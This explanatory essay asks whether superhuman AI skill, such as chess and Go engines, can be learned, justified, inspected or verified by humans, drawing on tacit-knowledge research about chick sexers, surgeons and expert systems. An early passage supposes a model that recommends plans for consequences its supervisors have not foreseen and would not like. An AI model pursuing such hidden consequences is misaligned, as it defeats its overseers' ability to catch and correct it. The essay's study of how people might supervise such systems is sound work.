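# Whether superhuman skill can be explained to humans: tacit expertise, machine intuition and checkable explanations

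## Tacit knowledge and the kinds of explanation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance and a bank clerk can spot a forged signature, but neither can describe the method well enough for someone else to do the same. Philosophers have written about this gap since the 1940s, mostly with people in mind. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the strongest systems get much of their ability from very large numbers of examples or practice games rather than from rules written by engineers.

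Some of these systems are superhuman, meaning that they perform a given task better than the best humans. Chess and Go engines are the clearest cases. When such a system gives an answer that looks doubtful, a checker, either a person or a weaker program acting for that person, has to decide whether it is right. If nobody can explain the system's best judgements to the checker, the checker must either reject them, and lose most of what the system is good for, or accept them on trust. In a board game, a wrong choice loses one game at most. *Debate update*, a report by Barnes and Christiano on AI safety experiments, describes a more serious case, in which a model recommends a plan because of consequences that its supervisors have not foreseen and would not like. A supervisor who had all the model's information about the plan would foresee them too, and could train the model not to make such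 plans.

People might be able to break a superhuman skill into explanations that a weaker checker can verify, or learn the skill themselves. Otherwise, they must trust it on other grounds. Which of these is possible depends largely on what counts as an explanation and what kind of knowledge the skill consists of.

### Skill and rules

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is the bicycle. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, states the rule that keeps a rider upright: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer into the lean along a curve whose radius r obeys

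r ∼ v²/α

The rule follows from elementary mechanics. For a small lean α, gravity tips the rider over with an acceleration of about gα, where g is the acceleration of free fall, and riding a curve of radius r at speed v pushes her back up with v²/r. The two balance when r = v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second and a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the radius is roughly 25 metres. Nobody has ever learned to ride from this formula, and riders follow it without having heard of it.

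Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of the thing she attends to, such as staying on the road, and subsidiary awareness of the many small things she relies on while attending to it, such as the movements of her muscles. She can describe what she attends to but is unsure, or wholly ignorant, of what she relies on. If she turns her attention to what she relies on, her performance suffers, as when a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can no longer play.

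In an experiment that Polanyi cites, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but picked out the wrong ones when asked to identify them. Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. The subjects could not say what they had learned, but the experimenters could have stated it in one line because they had the list of shock syllables.

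Polanyi allows for some analysis of tacit knowledge. Motion studies, which film or measure a skilled movement and split it into parts, can identify some of what a skilled person does, and he grants that this may help in training. But he argues that the person had the skill before anyone made the study, and that such studies stay incomplete because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still find the knack of putting them together. He gives a similar answer to the objection from teaching. A teacher does pass on skills, but the instructions leave a gap, and the pupil has to discover by his own effort what the teacher could not say.

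The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a similar point using a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a maxim about when to use the others does not help, since he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle finds the same regress in reasoning. A pupil may understand the premisses and conclusion of an argument but fail to see that the conclusion follows. If the teacher adds "if these premisses are true, the conclusion is true", the pupil can accept that as well and still not see it.

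Ryle's regress applies to people who check explanations as much as to chess players. Any explanation has to stop at steps that the checker can see are right, and it can stop sooner for a more skilled checker. An explanation that takes ten lines for a grandmaster might take a thousand for a beginner. Polanyi goes further and concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, but one can accept the earlier points without accepting this claim.

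### Four meanings of "explainable"

People who ask whether a system's skill is explainable may want any of four things:

1. Learning: a person acquires the skill and can then do the task without the system.
2. Justification: a checker sees why one particular answer is right, from reasons that the checker can follow.
3. Mechanism: a researcher finds out what inside the system produced the answer.
4. Verification: a checker establishes that the answer is right, with no account of how anyone found it. If a program returns two factors of a large number, the checker multiplies them and is done.

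The sociologist Harry Collins lists four ways of making knowledge explicit: elaboration, transformation, mechanization and explanation. He applies the last two to Polanyi's bicycle. The formula helps to explain cycling, and a robot with much faster reactions than a human might ride by following it, so he considers this part of cycling less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins, objects that the existence of such a robot cannot change what a human rider knows or how she knows it. The objection seems right, and it also applies to AI. Even a good written method for a task may not describe the method that a particular system uses, and it does not by itself give anyone the skill.

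### One move by a chess engine

A game engine shows how the four differ, because part of its work consists of explicit steps and part does not. Engines like AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built, have three components. The policy network is a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, in a single pass, using patterns it has learned over millions of practice games. The position evaluator, which is either another learned network or a second output of the same one, estimates how well the player to move is likely to do, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The tree search works through possible moves and replies one by one, using the policy network and the evaluator.

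The search proceeds in rounds. In each round it walks down from the current position, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the evaluator scores it, and the search adds that score to the averages of all the moves that led there. With c = 1 and N = 100, a move with P = 0.40 that the search has already tried 60 times gets a bonus of about 0.07, while an untried move with P = 0.01 gets 0.10. So the search mostly follows the policy network's suggestions but occasionally tries a move that the network rated low. After thousands of rounds, the engine plays the move that the search has tried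 most.

An engine can print this search as lines of play, such as "if the rook takes, the knight gives check and wins the queen", and a human can play them through on a board. It cannot print the learned pattern-matching in the same way. One can list the network's millions of internal numbers and repeat every multiplication, but those numbers have no labels that a chess player would recognise. The printed lines also depend on the networks. Each ends in an unexplained score from the evaluator, and the search leaves out a great many moves mainly because the policy network gave them a low probability.

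Suppose that such an engine, with seven pieces left on the board, makes a quiet king move that no grandmaster would have considered. The move is easy to verify, because programmers have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the correct result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. A checker can look up the new position and see that it wins, but the table contains no reasons. Whether the move can be justified to a human depends on the length of the win. If the move forces mate in four, the lines fit on a page and a club player can follow them. But in some seven-piece positions the shortest win takes more than 500 moves, and a complete set of lines would be far too long for anyone to read.

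A researcher looking for the mechanism might find that one pattern of activity inside the policy network had raised the probability of the king move, and that the same pattern usually appears when the enemy king is short of squares. That would explain why the engine proposed the move, but it would not show that the move was right, since the pattern could be just as active when the engine blunders. A student who played several thousand such endings against the engine might start to find these moves herself. She would have learned the skill in just the way Polanyi describes, but neither she nor the engine could give her coach a reason for the moves.

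Justification and mechanism are easy to confuse, because people who defend a decision usually claim to be reporting how they made it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A sound justification need not be faithful. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest expert may have to argue for a conclusion quite differently from how she reached it, because she used instinctive shortcuts and the listener has no reason to trust her instincts.

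In chess, tables of correct results exist only for small endgames. In other positions, verifying a move is a statistical task, in which strong engines play the position out many times and the wins are counted. The count is good evidence of how engines fare from that position, but weaker evidence of what would happen under perfect play.

### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step about what follows from what, as in logic and computation. The other is to learn and generalise from data, as when someone has seen so many cases that a new one looks familiar. In the literature on this subject, "intuition" usually means a judgement of the second kind, made quickly and without steps that the judge can report. The design of a game engine roughly follows this division, with a tree search that works step by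 step and two networks that generalise from past games.

Ryle's distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how resembles the one between explicit and tacit knowledge, but it is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used knowing-that to mean consulting instructions, such as recipes, to guide one's actions, and knowing-how to mean the ability to act intelligently without consulting them. For example, someone can reason well step by step without ever consulting a rule of logic.

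The hypothesis is a working assumption, and each of the two ways of knowing contributes to the other. During training, AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict the move that the tree search will choose. The network can then produce in a single pass a conclusion that first took thousands of explicit steps, but it keeps no record of those steps. Polanyi describes the same change in a learner driver, who starts with the text of a manual and ends with a skill in which the text has almost disappeared.

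For a checker, it matters whether a judgement made at a glance can be turned back into steps. Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, however long, in which a human could understand each step. They also note, from experiments in which people debated physics questions before a lay judge, that human experts can seldom produce such an argument in a reasonable time. It seems to them that an expert is justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than she can write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. She has concepts that the layperson lacks, and she may trust them because they have served her well before, which is hard to set out as a proof.

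### When no explanation exists, and when it is only too long

Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether "cannot tell" means that a person cannot tell everything at any one time or that nobody could ever tell it, a question raised in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes tacit knowledge that people could in principle describe if someone took the trouble, knowledge that belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle, and knowledge that belongs to a whole society, like the rules of a language. Ryle thought that one can always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, "in principle, if not in practice".

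Ryle is certainly right about board games. Chess and Go have fixed rules and players can see the whole position, so every true statement of the form "this move wins" has a complete proof, which gives the winner a good answer to every legal reply by the loser. But Go on a full-size board has about 10^170 legal positions, and for most moves of interest nobody will ever write such a proof down. The explanation exists, but every version that anyone knows how to write is too long to use. There may be a shorter one that uses concepts players do not yet have, but that is still a research question.

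Judgements about the world, by contrast, may be impossible to justify with a step-by-step argument of any length. Suppose a loan officer senses that an applicant will default, and she is usually right. No set of rules settles the matter, and her judgement is supported by the thousands of earlier applicants she has dealt with. She could present those cases with a statistical argument, but the argument would need a measure of which past applicants resemble this one, and she judges that resemblance by intuition. Her record gives a checker a reason to rely on her in general, but nothing to inspect in the single case.

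An argument too long to check in full might still be useful if checking a sample were enough. Suppose it has a million steps, and the checker can examine a thousand of them, picked at random. If a single wrong step makes the argument fail, the checker has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least one step in a hundred is wrong, the chance of missing every error is at most 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that two debaters who know the subject could do much better than random sampling by directing the judge to the weak point. Their experiments made them doubt this, and they concluded that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. To supervise a system that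 makes such decisions, they write, people would have to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what the system has learned from its data.

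## Human experts who cannot say how they do it

Psychologists were testing experts who cannot explain their judgements long before anyone had to supervise a superhuman machine. An advantage of studying human experts is that researchers can interview them, watch them work and then try out the findings on beginners. In a few trades, researchers have used these methods to work out what the experts were relying on but could not say.

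### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as early as possible, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Obvious signs such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. In the 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell the sexes apart on the day of hatching. The sexer squeezes open the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead.

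Chick sexing soon had a reputation for being beyond ordinary people. A writer in Canadian Poultry Magazine reported that nearly every mail brought letters asking whether only certain Japanese with an "extra sense" could learn it. Sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a difficult bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

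The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked on and off for almost two decades at a published figure of 18 chick vents without seeing any difference between the males and the females. He and Margaret Shiffrar then went to watch Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987, *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*). Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead in the vent was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Other sexers had rough words for the difference, calling males "round" and females "pointy", but none of the five professionals the researchers interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked.

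Biederman and Shiffrar then asked 36 students and staff at two universities, who knew nothing about chicks, to sort the 18 pictures. Participants at one university next spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, which explained where to find the bead and described the male's as round like a ball or a watermelon and the female's as flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a different order. The instructed group's accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, while the other group's fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The five professionals, who averaged 24 years of full-time work, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

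After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. When the researchers split the professionals into two random groups, those groups' scores correlated at only 0.57. This is fairly good evidence that the novices and the professionals were using the same feature.

This result does not show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. On live birds, the professionals reported a best accuracy of over 99 per cent, at about 960 birds an hour. They did badly on the pictures partly because rare and difficult types appeared as often as common ones. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rose to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining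 gap comes from using photographs. A sexer can press and release the bead on a live chick and watch its shape change, but in a photograph a hollow can look like a bulge, and all five professionals mistook one such female for a male. The novices also never had to hold a chick, open its vent without hurting it or decide in half a second. The design has two weaknesses as well. The researchers found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures that they used in the test, and the instructed and uninstructed groups came from different universities.

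An accuracy of 90 per cent would also have been too low for the job. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. The professionals said they had reached 95 per cent within a few months but had needed two to six years to reach their best, mostly because they had to learn rare types. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that the simple rule fails for some of these types, and that sexers recognise them one by one. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures would also help sexers learn these types faster, but they did not test the idea.

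Horsey argues that skills of this kind always rest on separate cues, even when the expert seems to take in the whole at once. His best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise words at a glance, but when experimenters ask "Is it a flower?" and show the word "rows", many say yes. They must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing. He also cites aircraft recognition. In 1940 Britain needed many more people who could tell enemy planes from friendly ones, but the few enthusiasts who could do it did not know how they had learned or how to teach it. Trainers worked out courses by trial and error, and instructors now point out the features to look for. Horsey makes a good case that such cues exist, but letters are few and easy to name. A judgement that depends on hundreds of weak cues at once would be much harder to write down as instructions.

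### What surgeons leave out

Unlike sexing a chick, which takes one look, an operation has dozens of steps. Surgeons teach by demonstrating and explaining, and researchers have measured how much their explanations leave out. The researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews in which they take an expert through a task, often with a recording of it, and ask what she noticed and decided at each point.

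Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons and listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions involved. While teaching, the most thorough surgeon had explained how to do half of the steps and mentioned 43 per cent of the decisions. The other two had explained 30 and 26 per cent of the steps.

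Studies of other procedures had similar results. Richard Clark, an education researcher who also worked on the colonoscopy study, led a comparison of ways to question surgeons about an emergency repair to the main artery of the leg. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports that surgeons who described the operation unaided left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. A structured interview produced a much fuller account, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which the surgeon cuts an emergency airway through the front of the neck. The experts explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. They gave 44 per cent of the steps on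 a master list when describing the procedure freely, and 66 per cent when prompted.

So even skilled interviewing failed to elicit a third of the list, and the list itself was probably incomplete. Researchers build such lists from what surgeons say in interviews, so the lists omit any step that no surgeon mentions. Some entries also name a skill without describing it, such as the colonoscopy decision to "determine how much you can push without causing harm". A trainee who reads this learns that there is a limit but still has to find it by feel. Sullivan and colleagues report that their analysis took about 30 hours for a single procedure.

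The recovered steps help learners. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) combined trials that compared training built on these interviews with conventional training. Surgical trainees who had the new training scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 higher on technical performance. These are very large effects, but the trials were small and nearly all used simulators or models. Two trials with medical students found no clear difference in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suspect that students need some surgical experience before they can use the extra detail, as one would expect from Ryle's regress.

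Interviews can also bring out knowledge that no textbook contains. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training course.

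### Missing steps and invented reasons

Experts also find it hard to see what a listener lacks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber popularised a name for this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They told some people how much certain companies had earned and asked them to predict what uninformed people had forecast. The informed people's predictions leaned towards the true earnings, although they had good reason to ignore those figures. Elizabeth Newton found a more striking case in her 1990 Stanford doctoral thesis, for which she asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and estimate how many a listener would recognise. They expected about half, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

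An expert's made-up reason is harder to catch than a missing step, because a learner who gets stuck on a missing step can ask about it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Asked why, they talked about the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation give whatever reason seems plausible for such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than looking inward and finding the cause.

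A shopper who praised the knit may still have been telling the truth about her impression, since the last pair may have felt better to her even if she didn't know why. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued more broadly in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they say it aloud during the task, but go wrong when asked later for causes they never attended to. Even when thinking aloud, though, the surgeons left out at least half of the steps. Interviewers who use cognitive task analysis therefore ask experts about particular incidents and infer from the answers which cues mattered, rather than simply accepting the reasons experts give. Language models can also misreport their own methods, and a later section discusses the evidence.

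### Stored patterns or something else

If an expert's reasons are sometimes guesses, what does her judgement consist of? Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field of AI, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, the situation gives the expert a cue, the cue calls up something stored in memory, and that provides the answer.

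He based this partly on an experiment with chess players. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, though later studies found that masters do remember random positions slightly better. So the master's advantage came from remembering groups of pieces that often occur together in games, rather than simply from a better memory. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns and needs about 10,000 hours to acquire them.

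The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts do not work by following rules. They described five stages from novice to expert. A novice chess player follows rules that mention only features anyone can recognise, such as the values of the pieces. With experience, she relies on these rules less and less, and an expert simply sees what to do because the whole situation resembles others she has seen. When an interviewer asks her for rules, the brothers argued, she falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner, which no longer describe what she does. They also reported that Julio Kaplan, an international master, more than held his own against a slightly weaker master while playing at five seconds a move and adding up numbers read to him at about one per second.

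Kaplan's games suggest that he was not reasoning step by step, but Simon could have agreed, since recognising a pattern takes no conscious effort. The two accounts differ over whether what the expert recognises can be broken down into features that mean the same in every situation. Chick sexing seems to fit both accounts. The shape of the bead is enough to sex most chicks, but for rare types, according to Biederman and Shiffrar, which features matter depends on what else the sexer sees. Even if Simon is right, a full explanation of a master's intuition would be very long. Reading 50,000 patterns at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, and the reader would still not recognise them at a glance.

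Explaining one judgement to a fairly strong listener is much easier. Kahneman and Klein note that Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but that these weaker players, who were still among the best in the world, could see that the idea was right when someone led them through it.

### Writing the rules down

From the 1970s, computer scientists put the dispute to a practical test by building expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. If experts worked by rules and could be helped to state them, such a program should perform about as well as the experts. The Dreyfus brothers predicted that it would reach competence but not expertise.

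The best-known early system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It used about 500 rules. In a 1979 evaluation, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for members of the Stanford faculty. In this narrow field, written rules did as well as specialists. INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of internal medicine, did less well. In 1982 its developers tested it on difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. It identified 25, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for publication identified 35.

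Doctors could also ask MYCIN why it was requesting a piece of information, and it would show the rule it was trying to apply. This explanation was faithful, because the program did work by those rules, but it was often a poor justification. William Clancey, who tried to use the rules for teaching, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. The specialist had known it, but nobody had written it in because the program could apply the rule without it. A student could therefore memorise the rule without being able to judge when to break it.

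Getting the rules out of experts was the slowest part of building expert systems, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of them, called it the bottleneck. The rules also needed constant upkeep. XCON, which the computer maker Digital used to check and complete customers' orders, grew from several hundred rules to more than 10,000 within a decade. It saved the company a good deal of money, in a field where the parts and their connections were already documented. Builders had less success where experts relied on perception or a broad sense of what is normal.

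Researchers can also write down an expert's judgement without asking the expert to explain it. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from 11 personality-test scores whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's decisions. When he applied the weights to new patients, they were almost always more accurate than the clinician they were based on, because a formula, unlike a person, always judges the same case the same way. Anyone could check the formula, but it only imitated the clinician's answers and need not describe how the clinician reached them. Machine learning uses the same approach on a far larger scale, usually with millions of weights instead of 11.

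Written instructions can fail even between specialists. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed British physicists trying to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced. He found no group that had succeeded from published articles alone. Those who built a working laser had all dealt in person with someone who already had one, and talking to a well-informed go-between who had not built one did not help. The builders could not always say what mattered. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short, and some physicists copied a short lead from a working model before anyone realised that its length mattered. They could state the requirement once they knew about it, but until then a working laser was the only proof that someone had the knowledge.

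### When to trust an intuition

A doctor, a fire chief or a hatchery manager often has to act on an expert's judgement before anyone has found the words for it. Kahneman and Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question of whether this is wise. Kahneman had documented errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition:

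- The surroundings must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chick sexers meet both conditions. The bead is a valid cue, and colleagues could settle a dispute on the spot by cutting the bird open. The neonatal nurses largely meet them too, since an infection usually gives early signs and the nurse soon learns whether the baby was ill. The link between cues and outcomes can be statistical, as in poker, where a skilled player makes better bets but still loses some hands.

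Political forecasters mostly fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term predictions over some 15 years and found that the experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the distant political future is too complex to predict. They reach a similar conclusion about picking individual shares, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

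Other experts have plenty of practice but get poor feedback. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how well each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. Feedback can also mislead, as in a story Kahneman and Klein retell about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

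Comparisons with simple formulas suggest that such cases are common. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, comparing experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Many of these tasks had weak cues, which formulas can apply consistently but people cannot. Lending is one example, and Kahneman and Klein would replace loan officers with algorithms.

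The experts in these studies were often confident, but confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert is right. It depends largely on how consistent the evidence seems, and weak evidence can be perfectly consistent. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how sure an expert feels and to examine the environment she works in and how she learned it. They also warn that experts are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well and have no idea whether its shares are cheap. A fire commander with 20 years of practice may never have seen a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, so his sense of when a building will collapse comes from other kinds of fires.

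## What it would take to know everything a Go engine knows

A Go engine should be easier to study than a surgeon, because researchers can read every number inside it and test it on any position as often as they like. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to use this access to learn everything the best Go engine knows about Go. The best one that anybody could download was KataGo, a free program by David Wu that combines learned networks with tree search, as AlphaZero does.

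In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

Filan said that a person who succeeded should be able to do two things. The first was to predict how the engine would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without trying it out, such as an opponent copying the engine's moves on the opposite side of the board. The second was to write a new program that played just like the engine, without copying its numbers. The engine had to be the best of its day, so that understanding would have to keep pace with progress. He chose Go partly because an engine plans ahead, whereas most research on the insides of networks had studied how they recognise things. He said he would be surprised if the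 work took less than ten person-years.

### Instincts, rules and shortcuts

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the goal was realistic. He compared it to converting an athlete's instincts into a set of propositions, which he thought wildly unmanageable. Filan replied that the propositions would have to cover all the instincts but could take the form "in case y, it is a good idea to do x". Ngo thought this sounded like a return to hand-written rules, the approach behind MYCIN and other expert systems. He pressed the point because several plans for making AI safe relied on rapid progress in understanding networks, and he wanted their supporters to defend that assumption. Filan accepted that the goal would take a heroic effort, and he claimed no special reason to expect success.

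Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a more sweeping argument about language models. If readable rules could describe everything such a model does, the rules would amount to an expert system. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities must lie in what rules cannot describe. This does not follow, because the old expert systems contained only the rules that people managed to state and type in. A list of a billion rules extracted from a trained network might perform very well and still be useless to a reader.

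A participant in the discussion of Filan's challenge gave an example of knowledge that might be impossible to shorten. Part of what the engine knows could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the position that happens to predict the winner. Goldberg's formula for imitating a clinician had only 11 weights, and nothing guarantees that 20,000 can be reduced to a principle. Knowing what each feature stands for would help, and research on language models may be making progress on this. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Zvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that other researchers disagree about how big an advance this is. Even if every feature were labelled, a reader would still have to take in the weights.

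Another objection was that, in general, nobody can find out what a program will do except by running it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut leads to its result. According to Cheng, Wolfram argues that machine learning would lose the power of such processes if people insisted on being able to understand it. Suppose that an engine's network has 30 million weights and applies each of them at all 361 points of the board. Evaluating one position then takes about 11 billion multiplications. A person doing one per second would need more than 340 years, and the engine evaluates thousands of positions to choose a single move.

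Filan answered that he needed a shortcut for only one program, not every program, and that an inexact description would do if it captured the relevant details. This seems fair, since some long calculations in Go do have shortcuts. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, but players can usually tell whether the group will escape by looking along the diagonal for a stone that would save it. It is unknown whether most of KataGo's judgements have shortcuts like this. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. An inexact description could still be useful, provided its user knew roughly where it failed.

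In Filan's second test, the rewritten program, the most a programmer could aim for is a program with the same strength and style as the engine. Training starts from random numbers, and two engines trained in the same way from different starting numbers would probably play about equally well, yet choose different moves in many positions. She couldn't work out which of those moves a particular engine prefers from an understanding of Go, however deep. Rebuilding the training process isn't enough either. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang* that he spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, the engine that preceded AlphaZero. A programmer who does this understands how such an engine learns, but the new engine's knowledge is again a mass of unlabelled numbers.

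Some participants preferred a weaker goal, a system that could correctly explain the engine's understanding of any move, position or principle, one question at a time, so that nobody would have to hold all the knowledge at once. Paul Christiano pointed out that chess endgame tables already meet a very modest version of this goal, since they give the result, such as a win for White, for any position they contain. He has worked on a far more demanding version called universality, which a later section covers. In either version, the person asking still has to think of the right question.

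Go players already use KataGo in much this way. The American Go teacher Nate Morse described his method in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz. He forms a theory, for example that a certain move should gain him half a point, and enters the move. If KataGo's estimate drops by three points instead, the engine doesn't explain why, so he tries to work out the reason himself and adjusts the theory.

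### Understanding the engine and playing as well as it does

Some participants thought nobody could know everything a Go engine knows without being able to play it on even terms. Filan thought this was probably right, although the engine can do more computation than a person.

The answer depends on what the person must be able to do unaided. Someone who can predict every move the engine would make can play those moves herself, so she must be at least as strong as the engine. But a person may understand a system completely and still need a computer to use it. A programmer who builds an endgame table knows exactly how it works and can prove that its results are correct, but without a computer he might fail to win a position that the table lists as won.

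Filan noted that a person might play as well as the engine without knowing everything it knows. Similarly, two engines trained from different random seeds can play equally well with different weights.

### What players have learned without explanations

Professional players have learned from Go engines without waiting for anyone to explain them. Their best-known lesson came in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought this kind of move gave away too much, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. According to Smartmania's Czech retrospective, *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, AlphaGo estimated that only one person in ten thousand would have thought of it. One of AlphaGo's networks had learned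 to predict human moves from 30 million positions in strong players' games, so an estimate this low meant that the program was not imitating anyone when it chose the move. AlphaGo won the game, but that alone does not prove that the move was good, and the program gave no reasons for it.

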